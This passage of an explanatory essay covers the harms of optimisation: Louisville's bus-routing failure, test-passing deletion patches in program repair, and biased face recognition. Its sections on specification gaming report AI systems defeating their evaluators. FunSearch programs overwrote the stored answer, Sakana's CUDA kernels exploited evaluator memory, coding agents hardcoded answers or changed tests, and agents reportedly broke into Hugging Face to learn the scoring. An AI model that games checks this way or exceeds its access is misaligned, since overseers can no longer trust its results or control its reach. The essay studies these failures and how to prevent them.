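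Using GPS records, Prismatic Services found that 68 percent of recorded morning arrivals came after the bell. In the afternoon, 57 percent came after dismissal, and 16 percent were more than 45 minutes late. Some of these recorded arrivals may be false, because the district had set up the GPS boundaries around schools badly and some bus depots are close to schools.

Neither the audit nor the press reports describe an injured child, count the children whose parents could not find them, or measure any lasting effect on health or learning. The documented harms are fear, exhaustion, lost school time and exposure to dangerous roads.

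### From student experience to bus count

AlphaRoute began by sending the district a questionnaire about its objective and constraints. The district answered that its primary objective was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave later start times for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. The auditors, Prismatic Services, found that AlphaRoute's note on this answer began with "reduce bus count" and then covered which schools should start when. They object that the note left out crowding and long rides.

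This objection is only partly fair. Elsewhere in its notes, AlphaRoute lowered the maximum number of students per bus from 66 to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools, which makes buses less crowded but makes it harder to use fewer of them. The district had also hired the company because of a driver shortage, so the goal to "reduce bus count" fit the district's needs.

The routing did less to meet the goal of shorter rides. The district wrote that it had previously aimed to keep rides within 60 minutes but had allowed longer ones because of the shortage. AlphaRoute's notes give a limit of 70 minutes, or 90 for students at magnet schools, which offer special programmes and draw students from across the district. As with the dose limits in radiotherapy, a plan with rides just under the limit passes as easily as one with much shorter rides.

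AlphaRoute disclosed the trade-off in January 2023, when it told the district about a plan with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". But it did not say how many children would walk or ride further, or by how much, and the district went ahead without those figures.

Ten high schools and twelve middle schools also kept their 7:40 start, although some might have been able to start later without more buses. One of them, Atherton High School, used 23 buses in the morning, while two nearby elementary schools that started at 9:40 used 13 and 10. Swapping their start times might have given the teenagers two more hours of sleep without adding a bus. If the search counted only buses, it would have rated both arrangements equally. Prismatic Services found this swap using a map and bus counts, so a full routing might have revealed a problem with it.

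### Where the spare minutes went

The questionnaire also covered how long a bus needs at each stop and how early it should reach a school. AlphaRoute's notes gave less time than the district's answers in every case:

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each child to get on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
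| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10 minutes" | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the afternoon bell | ideally 15 to 20 minutes | 0 minutes |

Prismatic Services takes the question marks, which are the district's own, as a sign that whoever filled in the form did not know which figures the district was using. AlphaRoute may have had good reasons for its shorter times, and the notes date from an early stage, so they may not match the settings used for the final routes. But the auditors conclude that these changes made it easier to use fewer buses and probably harder to drive the routes on time. Arriving five minutes before the bell also leaves no time for breakfast in the cafeteria, which matters to children who depend on school meals.

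An invented run with 12 stops and 50 children shows how much difference the settings make. The time the bus spends standing at stops is:

District's figures: 12 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,220 seconds, or 20 minutes 20 seconds

AlphaRoute's figures: 12 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 610 seconds, or 10 minutes 10 seconds

If the plan uses AlphaRoute's figures but the district's are right, the bus finishes its run 10 minutes 10 seconds late. A driver who has three such runs in a row, with no spare time between them, falls further behind on each:

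| Run | Behind schedule | If the plan has the bus arrive 5 minutes before the bell | If it has the bus arrive 15 minutes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min 10 s | 5 min 10 s late | 4 min 50 s early |
| 2 | 20 min 20 s | 15 min 20 s late | 5 min 20 s late |
| 3 | 30 min 30 s | 25 min 30 s late | 15 min 30 s late |

If the true times lie halfway between the two sets of figures, the driver is still about 15 minutes behind after the third run.

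Underestimating how long bus runs take can make an impossible plan look possible. Suppose an average run takes an hour according to AlphaRoute's figures. It would take about 70 minutes according to the district's, so the same work would need 17 percent more bus time. A plan for 567 buses would then need about 660, and the district had just over 600 drivers. Comparing more plans would not have exposed the problem, because they would all have shared the error.

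The GPS records from 9 August fit this pattern. At schools that started at 7:40, 45 percent of the recorded arrivals were late, compared with 74 percent at 8:40 and 82 percent at 9:40. But any delay that builds up from run to run would produce the same pattern, so the records do not show that short stopping times were the cause.

Drivers also had more runs, which gave them more chances to fall behind. Before 2023 they usually had two in the morning and two in the afternoon. By January 2024, 57 percent of the buses had at least four in the afternoon.

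The plan also made routine use of an allowance for buses to reach a school up to 40 minutes after dismissal, which some district staff had meant for exceptions. In almost a quarter of the afternoon assignments, one bus served two or more schools that finished at the same time, so children at all but one of them had to wait even if the bus ran on time. A search will use an exception wherever it saves a bus, unless doing so worsens the plan's score.

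Using fewer buses also meant giving up familiar routes. Prismatic Services estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the routes no longer matched between morning and afternoon, so a child could have a different driver and stop on the way home. AlphaRoute told the auditors that keeping routes matched requires 10 percent more buses, but gave no evidence. Despite having fewer buses, the fleet covered 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, which both had 16 school days.

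### Wheelchairs, empty seats and dangerous roads

Prismatic Services lists several things that AlphaRoute's questionnaire did not cover:

- how much longer it takes to load a child in a wheelchair
- whether a smaller vehicle could fetch a few children from a remote area
- whether students from different schools could share a bus
- how far apart stops should be
- how many of the children assigned to a bus actually ride it

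The auditors accept that the district and the company may have discussed some of these elsewhere. But the plan did not account for equipment that some disabled students were legally entitled to, and it left special education students from five schools without stops.

AlphaRoute planned a seat for each of the 62,702 children entitled to one, but drivers counted only 51,109 on board in December 2023. Some families may have given up on the bus by then, but no district has every eligible child on board every day. The plan therefore had thousands of spare seats, even though its schedule had hardly any slack. Some districts that know how many children usually ride assign more to each bus than it has seats for. Doing the same in Louisville could have used some of the empty seats to allow more time in the schedule.

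AlphaRoute had asked in its questionnaire how far a child could walk to a stop, but not which roads a child could cross. The audit and an appendix give examples of what this can lead to. Two students had to cross Bardstown Road, a large road, without a crosswalk to reach their stop. Another child had to cross a road with a 35-mile-an-hour limit, also without a crosswalk, to reach a stop in a different neighbourhood. Another had to walk through a commercial area where the sidewalk was incomplete. Other stops were at traffic lights, or on the wrong side of the road when the bus could have stopped on the right side.

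Aaron Schecter, who studies how people come to trust automated systems too much, told Loller and colleagues that long early walks to a bus stop might be "algorithmically correct" even though parents would not want them. Schecter had not examined AlphaRoute's software, but his description fits these stops, because a walk can be within a distance limit and still be dangerous.

### Three reforms and 5,000 extra stops

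The district changed which schools children could attend, when schools started and how buses ran, all on the same day. The new school choice plan let families in western Louisville pick a school close to home, while many children kept their places at more distant ones. Staff expected this to require about 100 extra routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modelling. The district had planned to change start times at a few schools in August 2022, which would have been a useful test. In spring 2022 it decided instead to change everything together in August 2023.

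The routes also arrived late. According to Prismatic Services, the district expected the main routes in March 2023 but received the final ones on 17 July, 23 days before school started. Route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30 and lacked directions from the bus compound to the first stop. Transport coordinators, whom district leaders had largely kept out of the planning, worked 35 days in a row trying to repair the plan.

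During those weeks staff increased the number of stops from 33,363 to 38,389, a rise of 15 percent (the audit mistakenly gives 13). The superintendent, Marty Pollio, said that the district had not allowed drivers enough time for the new stops. According to Loller and colleagues, he said, "We had some room for error in our former schedule," and added that the district no longer had any.

Half of the extra stops were in the morning, an average of 4.4 for each of the 567 buses. If each stop added a minute of standing and two minutes of driving, an average bus would be about 13 minutes late by the end of its last run. That is less than half the delay in the invented example, though some buses must have had far more new stops than others. A schedule with more slack could have absorbed much of the delay.

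The reason the district needed so many new stops remains unclear. Prismatic Services blames gaps in AlphaRoute's plan. It estimates that staff added about 3,000 stops for children who had kept places at their old schools, 1,250 for children who had a stop for only half the day, 200 for two schools that were mostly missing from the plan, and just under 570 for other faults. These estimates add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number of stops added. The close match is suspicious because it leaves almost no room for the stops that Pollio said staff had also added for newly enrolled children and for parents who wanted a different one. Neither the district nor AlphaRoute could tell the auditors how many stops staff had added for each reason.

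### The dispute over the audit

AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the claim about the two missing schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a morning or afternoon stop. He also said that the company delivered a complete plan in early May, and that the district then asked for another based on new data. Emails support part of this account. The district sent student data on 13 June, and the final plans were ready on 7 July, ten days before the date in the audit.

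Tatia Prieto, who founded Prismatic and led the audit, stands by its findings. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* reports her reply that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations. An AlphaRoute representative had also told the auditors that the July routes were only meant to be about 80 percent complete, which would mean the company did not consider them ready to drive.

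Hanlon also accuses Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because it too advises school districts on routes and start times. The audit compares Louisville unfavourably with Anne Arundel County in Maryland, a Prismatic client that serves slightly more eligible students with 519 buses. Prieto replies that Prismatic sells neither algorithms nor routing software. Prismatic's advisory work is a reason to be cautious about the audit's opinions and estimates, but it matters less for the questionnaire and the GPS records.

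The district's leaders accepted 16 of 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. They objected mainly to what Prieto had told the school board, including the comparison with Anne Arundel, where much of the area is water.

### Earlier trouble in Ohio

Two Ohio cities were already unhappy with AlphaRoute's work. Loller and colleagues report that Columbus began running the company's routes in autumn 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract. The district could not adjust the routes quickly in AlphaRoute's software and returned to its previous supplier in the middle of the school year. Cincinnati paid $150,000 for an analysis in 2022, was not satisfied, and had to redo the routes and inspect every stop. AlphaRoute originated in Boston, which never adopted the school times the company's researchers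 proposed. Boston said it had used the routing software only in a limited way.

Prismatic Services criticises Louisville for not checking references in Ohio. A check could not have revealed these problems when the district first hired AlphaRoute in 2021, because neither Ohio contract had begun, but it could have before the school board approved the new start times in March 2023. Staff in Columbus had already been unable to correct a plan quickly once they had it, which was the weakness that hurt Louisville most in the summer of 2023.

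The Ohio cases are weaker evidence about optimisation itself, because they rest on short statements from the two districts and because a poor editing tool can ruin a good set of routes.

### Louisville's buses up to 2026

When elementary and middle schools reopened on 18 August 2023, the last child got home at 7:43 p.m., according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS elementary and middle schools students return to class after six-day postponement* (2023). Soon after the high schools returned, the last child was getting home at about 7 p.m. But the buses were still unreliable that winter. In a December survey by Prismatic Services, two-thirds of principals called transport "much worse" than the year before. At schools that finished at 3:20 p.m. or later, more than half of principals said their last bus came over an hour after dismissal.

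In April 2024 the school board voted to end bus service for nearly all magnet schools. The next school year began much better. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS students head back to school for a high pressure pivotal year* (2024) reports that 95 percent of students arrived before the bell and that the last child was home by 7 p.m. But families had to take over much of the transport, and nearly all of the 2,000 students at one magnet high school now had to come by car. Critics called the cut unfair to students whose families could not afford private transport.

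By August 2026, Jefferson County Public Schools had more than 700 drivers and a new routing system (WDRB, 2026). In 2023, some drivers had practised their routes unpaid in their own cars, one of them told Louisville Public Media (2023). For 2026, the district announced two extra days of paid practice and three full rehearsals. *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop* (Schanie) reports that the district still moved a child's stop to an unsafe road in August 2026, then moved it back within a day of the first news report.

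### How much of the failure belongs to the optimisation

The optimisation probably contributed more to the lateness that lasted all winter than to the chaos on the first day. Within two weeks, the last students were getting home about three hours earlier, although the district had not redesigned the routes. Unfamiliar roads, missing stops and late delivery therefore probably caused much of the first day's delay. But those problems don't explain well why buses still came an hour late in December, when drivers had been on the job for four months. A more likely cause is that each bus was scheduled to do too much in the time available.

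The driver shortage only partly excuses the plan, because the district had other options, such as cutting services or delaying the school choice reform. These options were unpopular, and they looked unnecessary because the plan appeared to serve everyone with 567 buses. When the district did cut services a year later, far more children got to school on time.

Only part of the harm counts as unintended. If AlphaRoute's plan omitted most of two schools, that was a defect in the product. Several days before school started, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected delays of 20 to 30 minutes. But nothing in the audit suggests that anyone expected a child to get home at 10 p.m., and the lack of slack helped turn the expected delays into much longer ones.

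## How can minimising errors harm people?

Searches that save steel or buses can remove something that was protecting people. Searches that reduce errors can also harm people, even though they sound safer. They can reduce only the errors that their evaluator counts. Sometimes the count falls while the errors remain, as when a change to a program hides a fault from the tests without fixing it. In other cases the total number of errors falls, but some people suffer more of them than before.

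### Program repair

Programmers check their software with a test suite, a set of inputs each paired with its expected output. Automated program repair uses a test suite as its evaluator. It starts with a program that fails at least one test, generates many small changes to the code, called patches, and runs the tests with each patch in place. The search minimises the number of failed tests and succeeds when a patch brings that number to zero. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every test, and correct if it fixes the fault.

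Suppose a hospital's prescribing software should reject any order for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. A bug makes it count every tablet twice, so it rejects a safe order for 3 grams. The test suite contains that order and 19 others for 2 grams or less, which the software accepts. The correct patch makes it count each tablet once. Another patch deletes the dose check. Both pass all 20 tests, so an automated search that minimises failed tests would score them equally. If the hospital installed the patch that deletes the check, its software would accept an order for 40 grams a day.

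Real repair systems have produced patches very like this one. The makers of GenProg, an evolutionary search, reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in programs such as the PHP language and the compression tool gzip. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, ran the tests again and studied the code. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 passed the tests and five were correct. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, did little better:

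| System | Bugs it reportedly fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The bugs were also a poor sample. In 36 of the 105 cases the programmers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no fault to repair.

GenProg accepted most of its patches even though they did not pass the tests, because the software that ran the tests was unreliable. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished normally, so a patch could ruin the output image and still pass. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could crash the script and GenProg's software would count the crash as a pass. These two weaknesses account for all 304 patches that GenProg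 wrongly accepted.

The 110 plausible patches matter more here, because they passed tests that worked as intended. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them had the same effect as a single deletion. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its fault, so removing the feature made that test pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, reopening a security hole from an earlier version that could let a remote attacker run code on the victim's computer. A patch for gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

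Qi and colleagues tested how much GenProg's search contributed by building Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, doing at least as well as GenProg on both counts. A deletion is sometimes the correct patch, but the comparison suggests that GenProg's more elaborate search added very little.

Qi and colleagues repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason it found no correct patches is that it could rarely form one from the changes available to it. Another is that its score gave the search almost no guidance. Most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a half-finished repair scored no better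 than the original program.

The same tests had worked well enough for human programmers, because a programmer who repairs the dose check knows what it is for and uses the tests to catch mistakes. She would not delete the check even if the tests would still pass without it. The search has only the tests to go on, so anything they leave out is an omitted variable.

GenProg's patches were research results, and Qi and colleagues do not report that anyone installed them. The patches show what such a search can produce, including a real security hole, but they are not evidence that it caused injury or loss.

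### Later repair systems

Later systems did better by using information that the tests do not contain. Prophet learned from programmers' past fixes what successful patches tend to look like and ranked its candidates accordingly. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet correctly repaired 14 of the same 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two. Systems that target one kind of fault, such as division by zero, also tend to produce better patches for it than a general search.

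But false repairs remained common. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) describes research in which, for many systems, most accepted patches gave wrong results on new tests. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers responded mainly by strengthening the tests, for example with software that generates new inputs. Some also began training models to predict whether a patch is correct.

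Language models have since made automated repair far more capable, but a patch that passes the tests may still not fix the bug. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) tested models on collections of known bugs and told them which part of the program contained the fault. Most of the plausible patches appeared within the first 30 attempts at a bug. Two of the researchers then read every plausible patch and compared it with the programmer's own fix, which was still how researchers identified real repairs ten years after Qi and colleagues' study.

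### Specification gaming

Deleting a feature to pass its test is specification gaming, because it meets the objective but defeats the purpose. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of which involve gaming. They distinguish flaws in the score from gaps in the environment, such as a simulator bug, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Three of their cases show how far a search can go beyond the task people intended.

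The first example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind used to look for new mathematics in 2023. A language model wrote short programs, an evaluator scored them, and the model altered the best ones. One goal was to find the largest possible set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch found larger sets than any previously known, making the biggest advance in 20 years on one version of the problem. But Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs gamed the evaluator. One found the correct answer stored in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Others returned the wrong type of number, or lists of identical values that the scoring code handled badly. These tricks harmed nobody. Novikov does not say how the team caught each one, though FunSearch's output is readable code, which makes inspection easier.

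The trick with the stored answer resembles the PHP failure. In both, the candidate ran where it could affect the software that judged it.

ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, shows a similar weakness in an evaluator that is a language model. It aims to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. One model writes each puzzle, and another reads it and labels the skills it needs. In an experiment that began with only three puzzles, the writing model added comments that described simple, unrelated code as requiring advanced skills. The labelling model's labels matched the comments, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but it could happen without any intention to deceive, because the system kept any puzzle that earned a new label. The researchers discovered the problem during the experiment and hid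 the comments from the labelling model. The damage was limited to a bad collection of puzzles.

In the third case, DeepMind and physicists in Lausanne trained a controller for a real tokamak, a device that uses magnetic coils to hold very hot gas, called plasma, in place. The controller learned by trial and error to keep the plasma stable, which surprised the physicists. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. The physicists feared this would eventually break the machine and asked the team not to use that method again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it still kept the plasma stable.

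Unlike the false repairs, the tokamak controller worked, but its objective left out the strain, which no engineer would have ignored. The account mentions no injury or breakage, but of the three cases this one came closest to physical damage.

Dharna and colleagues argue that language models have "supercharged" such failures. Their collection cannot establish this, because they chose the cases for being surprising and most date from before 2025. The cases do show that gaming occurs with very different kinds of search. In 2002, an evolutionary search meant to build an oscillator from electronic components built a radio receiver instead. The receiver picked up steady signals from nearby computers, which satisfied a test lasting two thousandths of a second.

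Experiments with coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, give a better idea of when gaming happens. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives these agents programming problems and records whether they cheat. In nine of the problems, the tests contradict the instructions or accept only one of several valid answers. One kind of faulty test requires a zero where the instructions call for positive whole numbers. Agents cheated much more often on these nine problems than on the rest. An honest solution is likely to fail such a test, so the surest way to pass is to copy the expected answers into the program or change the tests.

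Cheating also occurs without faulty tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which covers thousands of runs with three leading models, calls it a central failure mode of agents that repeatedly improve code. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored.

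### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that makes AI software run faster by rewriting kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models propose new versions of a kernel. An evaluator compares each version's output with that of a trusted program and measures how long it takes to run. The aim is to find the fastest version that produces a correct output.

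Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat the standard software on 186 of 250 tasks from KernelBench, a public collection of such problems, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. They also reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few tasks.

Outsiders soon found that they could not reproduce the gains. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that they bypassed the check on their output. Sakana confirmed this within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it bypass the correctness test in a number of cases.

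Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way a kernel can pass without doing any work. Suppose the evaluator runs the trusted program first and leaves the right answer in memory. If it then runs a new kernel that does nothing and reads the result from the same memory, it finds the trusted program's answer and marks the kernel correct. The lab has also seen models write a new kernel but never use it, or call an existing library instead of writing one.

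A kernel that does nothing is faster than any kernel that does the calculation, so the search will select it if it passes the check. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Sakana's follow-up paper, gives examples of cheating kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

The more modest results may have been closer to the truth. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha put the corrected gain at about 10 to 100 percent, rather than a hundredfold. The original median speed-up of 1.52 times, a gain of 52 percent, falls within that range. A few wildly wrong results hardly change a median, even when a headline about the best results depends entirely on them.

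None of these accounts reports harm to anyone outside the company, but the false results could have spread. Sakana had released more than 17,000 kernels as a "verified" collection and suggested that others train their own models on them. A model trained on kernels that cheat might learn to write more of them. Sakana's follow-up paper describes stricter tests and language models that check for incorrect kernels before the search accepts them.

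### When the average improves and some people lose

Tests on new inputs can expose a false repair or a kernel that does nothing, but they may not reveal the harm in a design that really makes fewer errors while concentrating them on a small group.

Suppose 90 percent of a system's users belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Design 1 errs on 2 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Design 2 errs on 4 percent of each. The overall error rates are:

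Design 1: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent

Design 2: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.0 percent

A search for the lowest overall error picks design 1. If each of 10,000 people uses the system once, the errors fall as follows:

| | Errors among 9,000 people in group A | Errors among 1,000 people in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Design 2 | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Choosing design 1 spares 180 people in group A and harms 160 more in group B, a net reduction of 20 errors. People in group B now face ten times the risk of those in group A. The evaluator made no mistake, and the search worked as specified. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the search can choose a design that adds almost nine percentage points of error in group B for each one it removes from group A.

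The choice also depends on who is in the test data. If group B makes up a share p of the people tested, design 1's overall error is 2 + 18p percent, while design 2's is always 4 percent. The two are equal when p is one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Suppose group B is 10 percent of the test data but 15 percent of the real users. The search still picks design 1, but its error rate in use is 4.7 percent. Design 1 is then worse than design 2 on average as well as more unequal, and the test results don't show this.

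If the test data are right and every error does the same harm, design 1 causes less harm in total. Rejecting it would spread the burden more evenly, but 20 more people would suffer. Calculation can't settle the disagreement between someone who accepts design 1 because they care only about total harm and someone who rejects it because they think a tenfold difference in risk is unfair in itself.

But errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that each person uses the system 50 times a year, that errors occur independently, and that people can recover from a few errors but lose something important, such as a job, after five. With design 1, 98 percent of group B and 0.3 percent of group A would reach five errors, which is about 10 percent of all users. With design 2, about 5 percent of each group would. Design 1 therefore makes fewer errors but seriously harms twice as many people.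 If three errors were enough to cause such a loss, however, design 1 would seriously harm 17 percent of users and design 2 would harm 32 percent. An engineer has to know how harm builds up with repeated errors before she can tell which design is safer.

Equality alone would also be a bad objective. A design that errs on 20 percent of each group has no gap between them, but it helps nobody in group B and makes group A much worse off than either of the other designs does.

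### A search for fairer face recognition

Researchers have measured whether face recognition designs with fewer errors also treat groups more equally. For *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 existing types of neural network in various ways, for a total of 355 training runs. They used gender-balanced subsets of two large photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2.

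The network made an error when the photograph it rated most similar to a given one showed a different person. A photograph's rank is the number of pictures of other people that the network rated more similar to it than a picture of the same person, so a rank of zero means no error. The rank disparity, used to compare results for men and women, is the difference between their average ranks.

Among networks with less than 30 percent error, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A developer who picks the network with the fewest errors therefore learns little about how evenly those errors are distributed across groups. The most accurate networks had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA. The data had a balance of men and women, so group size cannot explain the gaps, and unequal errors can arise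 even without a small minority like the one in the worked example.

Dooley and colleagues then ran a search that scored networks on both error and rank disparity. They started from the Dual Path Network (DPN), which had the lowest error in their first experiment. They replaced its repeating block with three operations, each with nine options, which gives 729 possible networks. The search also chose training settings. Scoring a network required training it, so the search trained most candidates briefly and only the promising ones fully.

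The search produced three candidates for CelebA and one for VGGFace2. Dooley and colleagues trained each of them three more times and tested them on photographs that the search had not used. The table compares some of these candidates with existing networks, before and after a standard method of reducing bias. In that method, the developer deliberately mislabels some training pictures of the group that the network recognises better.

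| Network | Error | Rank disparity | Error with wrong labels added | Rank disparity with wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: search result 000 | 3.25 percent | 2.18 | 5.20 percent | 0.03 |
| CelebA: search result 680 | 3.22 percent | 1.96 | 12.42 percent | 4.50 |
| CelebA: ArcFace, an existing system | 11.30 percent | 4.60 | 13.56 percent | 2.70 |
| VGGFace2: search result 301 | 3.66 percent | 0.23 | 4.95 percent | 0.18 |
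| VGGFace2: DPN | 3.56 percent | 0.27 | 5.87 percent | 0.32 |

On CelebA the new networks beat ArcFace on both measures, so in this case greater equality did not reduce accuracy. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives ArcFace's error on CelebA as 4.35 percent. On VGGFace2 the network found by the search had a slightly smaller disparity than DPN but made slightly more errors.

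The most striking figure in the table, the disparity of 0.03, deserves caution. Dooley and colleagues describe it as a 98.9 percent improvement on the best existing network. But adding wrong labels also raised the network's error by 60 percent, from 3.25 to 5.20, so some of the new equality may have come from making the better-served group worse off. The same method made result 680 and the third CelebA candidate much worse on both measures. When one combination out of many does so well and similar ones do so badly, part of its success may be luck, as the optimiser's curse would predict.

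There is better evidence that the new networks are useful beyond the test used to select them. The search considered only gender, but its networks also had smaller gaps between races and between age groups than existing networks, on two other collections of photographs and by five measures. This may be because they retain less information about group membership. A simple program correctly identified a person's gender from the final layer of result 301 only 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 percent for three versions of DPN.

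These laboratory results come from a few collections of photographs, including one of celebrities. Dooley and colleagues say their findings need thorough study across different populations before anyone relies on them in a working system. They also warn that reducing bias in face recognition does not justify using it for a given purpose.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Errors in face recognition have already hurt people. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home near Detroit in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. That June, NPR reported that face-recognition software had wrongly linked him to a theft of watches. The software had matched a still from a shop's security video to his driving-licence photograph. Prosecutors dropped the case, and in 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000.

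Dooley and colleagues state that bias in face recognition has led to several false arrests of innocent Black men in the United States. They cite a finding that some systems are 10 to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for a Black or Asian person than for a white person. If the ratio is 10, nine out of ten false matches of Black people would not have happened if their false match rate had been the same as white people's. This is good evidence that unequal errors put some people at much greater risk of a wrongful arrest. We can't tell from it whether the inequality caused any particular arrest, since even a system with equal error rates would sometimes match the wrong person.

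There is also no evidence that a design search caused Williams's arrest. Choosing a network only for its low average error could have produced unequal errors of this kind, but so could training it on too few pictures of Black people. The police also made choices that turned a false match into an arrest. They relied on a poor image, then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. The contractor picked out Williams, which looked like independent confirmation but was based on the same video as the software's match.

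A more accurate network might not have protected him. In Dooley and colleagues' tests, every person had another photograph in the collection, so there was always a correct match. But police may search for someone whose picture is not in the database. If the software must always return the closest face, it will then return an innocent person's, however few errors the network made in the laboratory.

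## Which changes to the search prevent these failures, and what do they cost?

A face recognition test in which every person has a match leaves out people with no match, whom police will encounter. A list of loads can similarly leave out a sideways push. The most direct fix is to add the missing condition to the search. Other fixes limit the harm from conditions that are still missing. All of them have drawbacks, usually more material, more computing time or a worse score.

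### Planning for the worst condition

Robust optimisation chooses the design whose worst result over a stated set of conditions is best. If x is a design from the set X, u is a condition from the set U, and f(x, u) is the result, with lower values better, the search solves:

min over x in X of [ max over u in U of f(x, u) ]

Suppose one television bracket sags 1 millimetre under the television's weight and bends 30 millimetres when a visitor pushes it sideways. A second bracket, made with the same amount of steel, sags 1.2 millimetres and bends 3 millimetres. An ordinary search that tests only the television's weight picks the first bracket. A robust search over both conditions picks the second, because its worst result is 3 millimetres instead of 30. But if U contains only the television's weight, the robust search also picks the first bracket.

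Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put into U every combination of small forces at the chosen joints, up to a fixed size, rather than listing stray forces one by one. This gives infinitely many conditions, but if the forces form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), the problem becomes one a standard solver can handle.

For the six-joint truss with one joint dangling from a single bar, the robust search included stray forces a tenth the size of the listed load. It added three thin braces, which use 3.5 percent of the steel. Compliance under the listed load rose from 16.000 to 16.148, or 0.9 percent, while the worst compliance over the whole set of loads fell from infinity to 17.4. In a larger cantilever, a stray force only 0.5 percent as big as the main load had produced more than eight times the compliance. Correcting that raised compliance under the main load by 0.24 percent.

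Robustness sometimes meant a larger loss of performance. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed small towers with three, four or five sides, under forces that twist the top. The forces acted all at once in half of the cases and one at a time in the rest. In the table, the ordinary design's compliance under its listed loads is set to 1, and stray forces can be up to 30 percent as large as those loads.

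| Tower | Robust design, listed loads | Ordinary design, worst case | Robust design, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sides, forces together | 1.003 | 67.8 | 1.003 |
| 4 sides, forces together | 1.003 | 109.9 | 1.003 |
| 5 sides, forces together | 1.002 | 24.6 | 1.002 |
| 3 sides, one force at a time | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| 4 sides, one force at a time | 1.29 | 37.7 | 1.29 |
| 5 sides, one force at a time | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.56 |

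When the forces act together, robustness requires almost no sacrifice. The ordinary three-sided tower had 0.0012 percent of its steel in the bars around the top, and raising this to 0.1 percent steadied it. When the forces act separately, the loss varies a lot. It is 29 percent for the four-sided tower, which avoids a disaster, and 56 percent for the five-sided one, where the worst case improves by 8 percent. That improvement seems too small to justify the loss.

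Ben-Tal and Nemirovski concede that it is hard to say which design is better for the separate forces. As a compromise, they suggest that the engineer first find the best possible worst case, then minimise compliance under the listed loads while letting the worst case be up to, say, 10 percent worse.

Their set U contains forces but no crooked bars, and their evaluator does not include buckling. The robust trusses could therefore still be sensitive to imperfections. An engineer could add shape errors to U, but only with an evaluator that calculates their effect.

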